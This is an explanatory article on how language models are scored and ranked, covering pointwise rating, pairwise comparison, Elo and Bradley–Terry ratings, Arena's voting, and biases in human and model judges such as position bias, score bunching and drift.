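# Pairwise comparison, pointwise rating and Elo ratings for scoring language models

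## How judgements become a ranking

Pointwise rating and pairwise comparison are two ways of evaluating language models' answers. In pointwise rating, a judge (a person or another language model) scores one answer on its own. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many pairwise comparisons into one number for each model. Developers and researchers use these methods to rank models on open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists.

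Many tests need no judge. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, and a program can run code against test cases. But people also ask for things that no program can mark, so somebody has to read the answers and form an opinion. The prompts published by Arena, a public website for comparing models, include a request for a scene in which a wicked lamia coils around a human adventurer, and another for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper on the website, that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable.

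Ranking models takes three steps. An organiser collects prompts and has the models answer them, a judge evaluates the answers, and a calculation combines the judgements into one number per model. The choice of prompts determines what the ranking measures. Chiang and colleagues had gathered conversations that were 77% English and 5% Chinese by January 2024, so a rating computed from all of them mostly reflects how well a model answers English speakers.

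### Asking the judge

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a pointwise and a pairwise instruction for a judge that is itself a language model. Under the pointwise instruction, the judge must consider one response's helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return only a whole number from 0 to 100. Under the pairwise instruction, the judge must decide which of two responses to the same question is better. Its answer, called a verdict, can be A, B or a tie, but it should keep ties for responses that are truly indistinguishable.

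Pairwise and pointwise judging suit different jobs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models grade people's mathematical reasoning, associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute assessment, such as grading against a rubric. Knowing that one student's proof is better than another's does not establish how many marks either deserves. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they saw no easy way to hold many different users to one consistent grading standard, whereas any user can say which of two answers they like better.

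### Adding up the answers

Evaluators usually average pointwise scores, so a model with a mean of 82 ranks above one with a mean of 79. The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

Win rates can mislead when models face different opponents. A model that plays only weak rivals can win three quarters of its comparisons and still be worse than one that wins half of its comparisons against the best. On LMArena (Arena's name in 2025), the mix of opponents varies from model to model because the site shows new models and top-voted models to visitors more often than others.

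Two other methods account for how strong each model's opponents were. Both assume that a model's strength is a single number, which they estimate from the verdicts. Online Elo updates two models' ratings after each verdict and then discards the verdict. A Bradley–Terry fit keeps all the verdicts and finds the strengths that best explain them together. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which applies the idea to exam questions instead of chatbots, recommends this joint estimate over simple win counting when the judge has compared only some of the possible pairs.

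Collecting judgements and combining them into a ranking are separate decisions. The same pairwise verdicts can be used to calculate a win rate, an online Elo rating or a Bradley–Terry fit. Pointwise scores can also be converted into pairwise verdicts, by counting an answer that scored 85 as having beaten an answer to the same prompt that scored 80. An experiment that compares "Elo" with "scoring" therefore changes both how judgements are collected and how they are combined, and either change could explain a difference in the results.

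### Strength, win probability and the Elo scale

The win probability is the chance that a judge prefers one model's answer to another's on a randomly drawn prompt. Because it is an average over prompts and judges, a model with a 64% win probability against a rival can still lose nearly every time the prompt asks for a poem.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), in the notation of *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). If one model's strength is 3 and another's is 1, the first has a 75% chance of winning. Taking logarithms, with λᵢ = log πᵢ, turns the ratio of strengths into a difference, λᵢ − λⱼ, and the win probability is an S-shaped logistic function of that difference.

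Leaderboards usually present the difference in the units of chess, the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the first model's rating minus the second's, and E is the first model's win probability. A 100-point gap means a win probability of 64%, and a 10-point gap means 51.4%. Doubling a model's πᵢ adds about 120 points to its rating. The preference margin δ is the distance between the win probability and one half.

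| Gap in points | Win probability | Preference margin δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.014 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.140 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.409 |

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 200 points to every model leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. The organiser can therefore choose the average rating. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a leaderboard for speech generators, explains that the site centres its Bradley–Terry ratings on 1500 so that they read like familiar Elo scores.

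*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the first model on the general text leaderboard at 1527 points and the thirtieth at 1482 for the week of 16–22 November 2026. That 45-point gap gives the first model a win probability of about 56% against the thirtieth, which would still win about 44 comparisons in 100.

### From psychology and chess to chatbots

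The statistical methods are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a law of comparative judgment, which treats each choice between two things as a noisy reading of their positions on a hidden scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model for use in chess. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) dates his paper to 1929, while Hamilton and colleagues date it to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. Thurstone's version has a slightly different curve, but Hamilton and colleagues observe that the two usually give very similar results in practice. Arpad Elo's system added a quick way of updating a player's rating, and chess has used it for official rankings since the 1960s, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports*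 (2017). Elo ratings for language models reached a wide public in May 2023, when the research organisation LMSYS announced a website where anyone could compare two chatbots. The announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), included a first table of Elo ratings, with the open model Vicuna-13B on top at 1169. The site had collected 4,700 valid votes by then. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

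In December 2023, LMSYS switched Arena's ratings from online Elo to a Bradley–Terry fit. It had a record of every comparison, so it didn't need a rule that could be applied game by game, as chess federations do. It also had little reason to give recent comparisons more weight, because most language models have fixed weights and don't improve or decline as chess players do. The two methods gave nearly the same average ratings and order of models, but the Bradley–Terry ratings were more stable.

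People often use the name "Elo" for Bradley–Terry ratings. In January 2026, LMArena's *FAQ* still said that votes updated each model's score through the Elo system. Arena's *FAQ* now names Bradley–Terry and calls it similar to Elo, but IT之家 still labels the scores "ELO". Many published "Elo scores" for language models are also Bradley–Terry fits on the Elo scale. Rating gaps convert to win probabilities in the same way for both, but only online Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive.

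### How a visitor votes on Arena

A visitor to Arena types a prompt of their choice, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. If neither answer stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with both models. In 2023 and 2024, the site offered four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next response (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*).

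The models are anonymous so that their reputations cannot win them votes. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count towards the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. The voters are unpaid, which LMArena regards as a strength because people vote on questions they wanted answered. Relying on volunteers also means that the voters are self-selected.

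By mid-2026 the site had gathered more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported just over 10 million evaluations on 29 June and did not explain the difference. Any one model's rating rests on far fewer votes than either total; the model leading the text ranking in late November 2026 had 4,262.

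### Random and systematic error

Random error is one of the two ways judgements go wrong. It comes from chance, such as which prompts came up, who was voting, or whether a tired judge misread an answer. It has no consistent direction, so it shrinks as judgements accumulate. On the November leaderboard, the leading model had 4,262 votes and an error margin of 10 points either way. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes, about 20 times as many, and a margin of 3 points.

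Systematic error shifts results in the same direction every time, so collecting more judgements does not remove it. Examples include position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, and a change in judging standards over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 anonymous Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Harder prompts could also cause such a rise, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for difficulty and topic, and it appeared on easy English prompts too. They had to use labels for difficulty and topic because the public record contains no prompt text.

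In pairwise choices between the two models, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. If a judge becomes stricter, both answers in a pair are marked down equally, so the choice between them doesn't change. A pointwise score does change with the judge's standard, so the same score may not mean the same thing in 2023 and 2024. However, comparison cancels only errors that affect both answers equally, so it doesn't correct for a judge who favours the longer answer in every pair.

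### Speed, precision and stability

A method's speed depends on how long each judgement takes and how many it needs. Scoring the answers of 100 models to one prompt takes 100 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Organisers rarely compare every pair, but pairwise comparison can still require many more judgements. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which had a language model judge conversations on a set of features, needed 32,000 calls to the judge for pairwise comparison and 2,400 for pointwise rating. Pointwise rating needed more careful wording, because the researchers had to define a scale and steer the judge away from the middle of it to stop the ratings clustering between 5 and 7 out of 10.

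A method's precision is the smallest difference it can detect with a given number of judgements. In late November 2026, Arena's top two models scored 1527 and 1520, with error margins of 10 and 5 points. The seven-point gap corresponds to a win probability of 51.0% for the higher-rated model, and the margins were too wide for the votes to establish which model was better.

A ranking is stable if it stays the same after small changes, such as the loss of a few votes, a different set of opponents or, for online Elo, a different order of votes. Stability depends on how close the models' scores are as well as on how well the organiser has measured each model. The models in seventh to tenth place on the same leaderboard had between 1501 and 1503 points, so a gain of two or three points, too small for any user to notice in the answers, could move a model from tenth place to seventh.

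## Pointwise rating: giving each answer its own score

A pointwise judgement starts with instructions that tell the judge what to look for and which numbers to use. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The judge receives a task, one answer and a rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 5. The rubric defines scores below 1 as unacceptable, 1 to below 2 as poor, 2 to below 3 as fair, 3 to below 4 as good, 4 to below 5 as very good, and 5 as excellent. An answer needs at least 4.0 to pass.

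Some rubrics ask for several scores, such as one for clarity and one for accuracy. If the judge gives them all in a single reply, its overall impression tends to influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models mark school essays and found that scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect among the cheaper models. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric scoring, makes separate calls for this reason, although doing so multiplies the number of judgements.

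The organiser repeats the judgement for every prompt and averages the scores. All the models should answer the same prompts, because some prompts get low scores whichever model answers them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Arena prompts, and 74% of the variation in its scores lay between prompts and 26% between answers to the same prompt. If scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 15 and their variation splits the same way, two models that each answer 400 different prompts will have a gap between their averages with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If both models answer the same 400 prompts, the differences in difficulty cancel and the standard error falls to about 0.5. Reaching that standard error with different prompts would take nearly four times as many.

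Pointwise rating needs only one judgement per answer, so adding a new model to a leaderboard with 500 prompts takes 500 more judgements, and nobody has to judge the old answers again. Developers can also compare scores with a fixed threshold, as they do when they filter harmful output or choose training examples. A pairwise verdict can't replace this, since one of two harmful answers still wins. But a threshold is only useful if the scores are fine enough to separate the answers and a given score always means the same thing.

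### Coarse scales, bunching and ties

On a scale with few levels, answers of different quality get the same score. Adding levels helps less than expected because model judges leave most of them unused. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible numbers. Multiples of five made up 75% of one judge's scores, 96% of another's and nearly 100% of the third's.

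The researchers calculated how many levels a judge effectively uses by dividing 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen answers receive the same score. If a judge used ten levels equally often, that probability would be one in ten, so the result would be ten.

| Scale | Chance that two random answers tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
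| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The ranges cover the three judges. The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale but effectively provides only two to three times as many.

Ties are most harmful when scores are used to pick the best answer to a particular prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 used about 20 distinct scores on a 0–100 scale. When it scored pairs of similar answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Only 16% of those pairs had tied reference scores.

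Rounding matters less in an average over many prompts. Suppose a judge rounds to the nearest five and one model's answers are always two points better than another's. If quality varies evenly along the scale, a rounding boundary falls between the two answers on about 40% of prompts. The better model gains five points on each of those and nothing on the rest, so its average is about two points higher. This only works if the answers land on different parts of the scale, so adding prompts doesn't help when a judge gives nearly every answer the same score.

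Some judges use only a small part of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the scale, but two of Alibaba's Qwen judges put most of their scores near 10. A judge may also favour a particular number. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Llama models tended to answer 4 on a scale from 2 to 6, while Qwen 2.5 models tended to answer 2.

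In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) asked twelve open-weight models to score up to 1,400 examples of counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful messages). The models scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness, using three styles of prompt. The most extreme results came from four models, which gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of model, quality and prompt. Harshness can't explain this, because 1 was the worst score for three of the qualities but the best for aggressiveness. Converting these identical scores into pairwise verdicts would make every pair a tie.

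Human experts also used the bottom of the scale, but they distinguished between the replies. For coherence, they gave 612 replies a 1, 712 a 2 and 73 a higher score. The four models date from 2024 and had to return a score without any reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current judges. But size alone did not prevent uniform scoring. When the prompt broke each quality down into a series of questions, all three of the largest models gave every reply the same score for relevance, coherence and aggressiveness.

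### A finer score from the judge's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a digit or some other short piece of text). Before each token it computes a probability for every possible continuation. When a judge is about to write its score, it might give "4" a probability of 60%, "5" 30% and "3" 10%. The usual procedure keeps the most likely score, the mode, and throws the other probabilities away. An evaluator can instead multiply each score s by its probability p(s) and add up the results, which gives the mean of the distribution:

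mean score = Σ s × p(s)

Here is a made-up example with two answers on a 1–5 scale.

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

For answer A, the mean is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. The usual procedure gives both answers the same score, although the judge's probability was mostly split between 4 and 5 for answer A and between 3 and 4 for answer B. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a general proof that two score distributions can have the same mode but different means.

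*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found in its experiments that the mean consistently outperformed the mode, whether the judge scored answers one at a time, compared two or ranked several at once. One advantage of the mean is that it can break ties, which an evaluator forced to choose would otherwise have to settle by guessing. This helps whenever the mean breaks ties correctly more than half the time.

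The mean doesn't show how much a judge's scores vary. A judge that is equally likely to give a 1 or a 5 has the same mean, 3, as a judge that always gives a 3.

Letting the judge reason before it scores weakens the method. In the same experiments, written reasoning narrowed the spread of the probabilities. The judge's own text largely determines which number comes next, so the mean adds little information beyond the mode.

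*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) sets out a procedure for getting the probability of each score on a four-level scale. The evaluator finds the token that carries the score, looks up the probabilities of that token and its alternatives, drops any that aren't for valid scores, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, if three scores have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the model's provider doesn't return a probability for a score, it counts as zero.

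A program that reads only the first token of a judge's reply can misread a two-digit score. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) wrote its numbers one digit at a time, so such a program would have read a score of 85 as 8. Every answer would then have fallen below the study's quality threshold without an error message.

Many providers also restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, return at most five per token, down from twenty in the previous generation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) had to exclude several judges because of such restrictions, and it also needed judges that can work with their reasoning switched off. Without the probabilities, an evaluator can ask the judge the same question many times, with some randomness in its replies, and average the scores. In the example above, nine calls would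 estimate answer A's mean with a standard error of 0.2. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* used 64 calls per solution when it tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered.

### Whether a 7 always means the same thing

Scores are calibrated if a given number represents the same quality across judges, languages and times. A finer scale doesn't improve calibration, since a 7.2 can be as misplaced as a 7.

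Judges differ widely in how severely they mark. Sunkavalli had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Yet the correlation with human marks, which developers usually use to check a judge, was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so this check can't reveal that a judge marks every essay too low by the same amount. On a set of English essays, two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models differed by 15–33%.

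A fixed threshold turns such an offset into wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under one of the harshest judges. Averaging repeated judgements doesn't correct this kind of systematic error.

Changing the scale can also change the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models to rate the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then converted the results to a common range. Scores from the different scales matched well on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging how similar two sentences are, but much less well on open-ended answers and summaries. The 0–5 scale agreed best with human ratings overall. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found smaller errors with scales of 0–1 and 0–100 than with a scale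 of 1–7. The two findings may not conflict, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their 0–5 scale wasn't necessarily coarse. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point range.

The language an answer is written in also affects its score. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a 1–5 scale, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Scores were generally higher in languages with less text on the web. The researchers suspected that models score more leniently when they are less sure of a language. Uncertainty did correlate with higher scores,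 but language still made a difference after they controlled for uncertainty.

The same judges usually picked the better of two answers, with an accuracy above 90%, because both answers were in the same language and their scores shifted together. With a fixed threshold, that shift can change whether an answer passes. The researchers tested this most closely on reward models, which developers train to output a continuous score. When they set one threshold for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model correctly ranked two replies to a loaded question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian. The worse reply scored −4.51 in English and failed the threshold, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

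A leaderboard can largely avoid this problem by having every model answer the same prompts in the same languages. But when a developer compares one model's Hindi average with its English average, a gap of 0.4 points may come entirely from the judge.

Judges change over time as well. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, marks for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A similar upgrade from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. This weakens one of the main advantages of pointwise rating, because an organiser who adds a new model to a leaderboard after upgrading the judge has to score the old answers again to make the scores comparable. An organiser can't always keep the old judge, either, since the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study. Organisers can detect such changes by scoring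 a fixed set of answers again at regular intervals. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested, but the smallest change needed about 100.

### Rising standards among Arena's voters

Human judges' standards drift too. The best evidence comes from Arena, where votes are mostly pairwise but one button recorded an absolute judgement. For the work on voters' growing harshness described earlier, Chen and colleagues started from a public log of about 1.8 million votes. To rule out changes in the models, they kept only open models with published weights and dated versions that the maker had promised not to change, which left 106 of 129 models. They then compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates, so any change had to come from the voters, the prompts or the website.

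Suppose a voter with minimum standard r sees two answers, of quality q_A and q_B. In this design, the voter chooses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below that standard, i.e. max(q_A, q_B) < r. Otherwise the choice depends only on which answer is better.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Almost all of the increase came from votes that would otherwise have named a winner, and the share of ties stayed flat. Between January and August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner stayed flat, to within about 1.9 points either way. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in 2023, but the site had few votes then.

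The researchers also checked whether changes to the website could explain the trend. The voting page changed 56 times, but even among votes cast between one change and the next, the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by about one point a month. Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher on their next vote, so their standards seem to rise slowly. We can't tell from the votes whether people expected more of an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws.

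Across the whole site, the drift hid most of the progress that models had made. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

### Anchored rubrics and reference answers

Supporters of pointwise rating reply that organisers can define the scale more precisely. A rubric can describe each level, and the judge can also receive scored examples or a reference answer. Some evidence supports this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten models to rate how toxic sentences were on a seven-point scale. The models' average bias was 0.21 points with a minimal prompt, but only 0.12 with a detailed prompt that described the levels and gave examples. Detailed prompts made almost no difference to ratings of how positive or negative a sentence was, where the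 models already agreed closely with people.

Fixed reference items can also be used to correct for drift after the ratings are collected. Chen and colleagues followed 18 unchanged models, 17 of which received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the shift. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

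The usefulness of a scored example depends partly on where its score comes from. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which the judge scores one answer from the same category and is then shown that score whenever it rates other answers. This can keep a judge consistent with itself, but it doesn't tie the scale to any human standard. Enough human scores can do that. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which tested judges on Indian languages, rescaling a judge's scores to fit fewer than about 40 human-scored answers made the scores worse. Putting human-rated examples in the prompt worked better, though the correlation was still only 0.18. Seeing a score can also mislead a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* showed judges random low scores presented as coming from an earlier review, and concluded that such scores compromise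 a judge's independence.

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't correct its individual mistakes. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to correct the average of the harsh judge that had wrongly failed 56% of the set. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

*RealMath-Eval* gives the strongest evidence against relying on rubrics. Four models graded 224 exam answers by high-school students, with a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each. Their marks differed from the expert's by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers. A second person who marked 50 of the answers with the same scheme never differed from the expert by that much. In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was that far off, the most common problem was deciding how severely to penalize an error. The model often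 gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation mistake, where the human marker had applied the scheme strictly.

The judges did better on solutions written by language models, which are closer to what a leaderboard scores. Gemini 3 Pro missed by two points or more on 13% of these solutions, compared with 29% of the students' answers. The other three judges missed by that much on 17% to 43% of the model-written solutions. Newer judges may do better still, but an organiser who relies on a threshold would need to check them against human marks on the kind of answers they will score.

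## Pairwise comparison: choosing between two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the organiser labels the two answers A and B, usually in random order. When the judge is a language model, the organiser asks for the verdict in a form a program can read. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had their judges reply with A or B, or C for a tie.

Without a tie option, a judge that sees no difference has to guess. Guessing adds random error, and also systematic error if the judge tends to pick the first answer. A tie option helps only if the judge uses it, and some judges almost never do.

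LMSYS preferred pairwise comparison for Arena because its visitors share no grading rubric. Suppose two visitors both prefer model X's answer to model Y's. The strict visitor would give X 6 out of 10 and Y 5, while the generous visitor would give X 9 and Y 8. If the strict visitor scores only X and the generous one scores only Y, Y comes out ahead by 8 to 6. In a pairwise comparison, each visitor sees both answers, and X wins both votes.

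### Position bias and its two remedies

In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to come first. Some judges favour the first answer and others favour the second. Pointwise rating avoids this position bias.

Suppose a judge would prefer X's answer to Y's 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2) if order had no effect, and picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). In the logistic model, X's odds of winning are 3/2 × 9, or 13.5 to 1, when its answer comes first, and 3/2 ÷ 9, or 1 to 6, when it comes second.

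| Procedure | Share of comparisons X wins | X's lead on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 60% | 70 points |
| X always first | 93% | 452 points |
| X always second | 14% | −311 points |
| Random order, or both orders averaged | 54% | 26 points |

If the order of the answers is fixed, the result reflects position more than quality. Randomising the order removes the advantage of position on average and needs no extra judgements. In a small test, though, X may still come first more often than Y by chance. With 100 prompts, X's share of wins has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

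The other remedy is to ask about every pair twice, once in each order, so that each model comes first equally often. In this example, that lowers the standard error to about 2.2 points but takes 200 judgements instead of 100. Using 200 different prompts in random order would give a standard error of about 3.5 points with the same number of judgements, so asking in both orders is better here. This assumes X has the same chance of winning on every prompt. If its chances vary a lot between prompts, adding new prompts helps more.

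An organiser who presents the answers in both orders must decide how to count conflicting verdicts. In the example, X wins both times on about 13 prompts in 100, and Y wins both times on 6. On the other 81 the verdicts conflict, nearly always because the judge chose the first answer both times. Counting those prompts as ties gives X 54%, while discarding them gives X 69% of the remainder, which exaggerates its advantage.

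Neither remedy recovers the original 60%. The judge gives quality as much weight as before, but it favours the first answer so strongly that quality seldom changes the verdict. A calculation that ignores position therefore underestimates the judge's sensitivity to quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of this effect for closely matched answers. Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the chance that it picks the second. Averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D². In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the judge seems to have about 36% of its true sensitivity, and a 70-point lead shrinks to 26. Including position in the calculation corrects this.

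The formula closely matched what the researchers measured in 15 real judges. When they averaged over both orders, Llama-4-Scout appeared only 54% as sensitive as it did when they accounted for position. With a single judge, this shrinks all the gaps between models, so their expected ranking shouldn't change, but the smaller gaps are harder to detect. With several judges, the ranking can change. On one set of verdicts, Anthropic's claude-v1 ranked first when the calculation ignored position, but GPT-4 ranked first when it included position, as it did with human voters. An organiser can correct for position only by recording which answer came first.

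Swapping the order of the answers cancels only an advantage that comes from position. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues asked judges to choose between an English answer and an answer in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer. The researchers averaged over both orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, so position can't explain the general pattern.

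### Position bias in current judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Their own tests, from March and April 2026, gave lower figures for most judges. They used MT-Bench, a 2023 set of general prompts with human verdicts, and JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

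A judge can change its verdicts without favouring either position overall, so the researchers also measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. In a larger group of 21 judges, this gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models might do better in normal use.

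Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses separate measures for stability under repetition and consistency under swapping. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in the group and also the highest agreement with itself on repeated comparisons, at 0.992 out of 1.

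The figures depend heavily on how similar the two answers are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. LechMazur (2026) gave judges two lightly edited versions of the same story.

| Texts compared | Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| School texts, quarter of pairs with the widest gaps | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | Brocai and Becker |
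| Answers to general prompts | Median of 16 judges | 9% | Norman and colleagues |
| Answers to harder questions | Median of 16 judges | 17% | Norman and colleagues |
| School texts, quarter of pairs with the narrowest gaps | GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | Brocai and Becker |
| Two versions of one story | Median model | 45% | LechMazur |

GPT-5.4 did worst on the stories, changing 66% of its clear verdicts. Long answers can also lead a model to choose by position. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

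Even the favoured position can change with the task. Among pairs where swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text 97% of the time for the school texts but only 3% of the time for student essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly favoured the second answer when comparing summaries. An organiser therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on the kind of answers it will compare, rather than rely on published figures.

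A model whose verdicts often change with the order of the answers can still produce a good ranking. Google's small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. Most of Gemma's contradictions came on pairs close in quality, where two conflicting verdicts amount to a tie and have little effect on the ranking. It did better on pairs that were far apart, which largely determine the overall order. The top models on a leaderboard are often much closer in quality than these texts, so contradictions on close pairs matter more there.

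### Asking the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how often a judge changes its verdict when it compares the same two answers many times. The study used 29 tasks, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order. They also scored each answer on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10.

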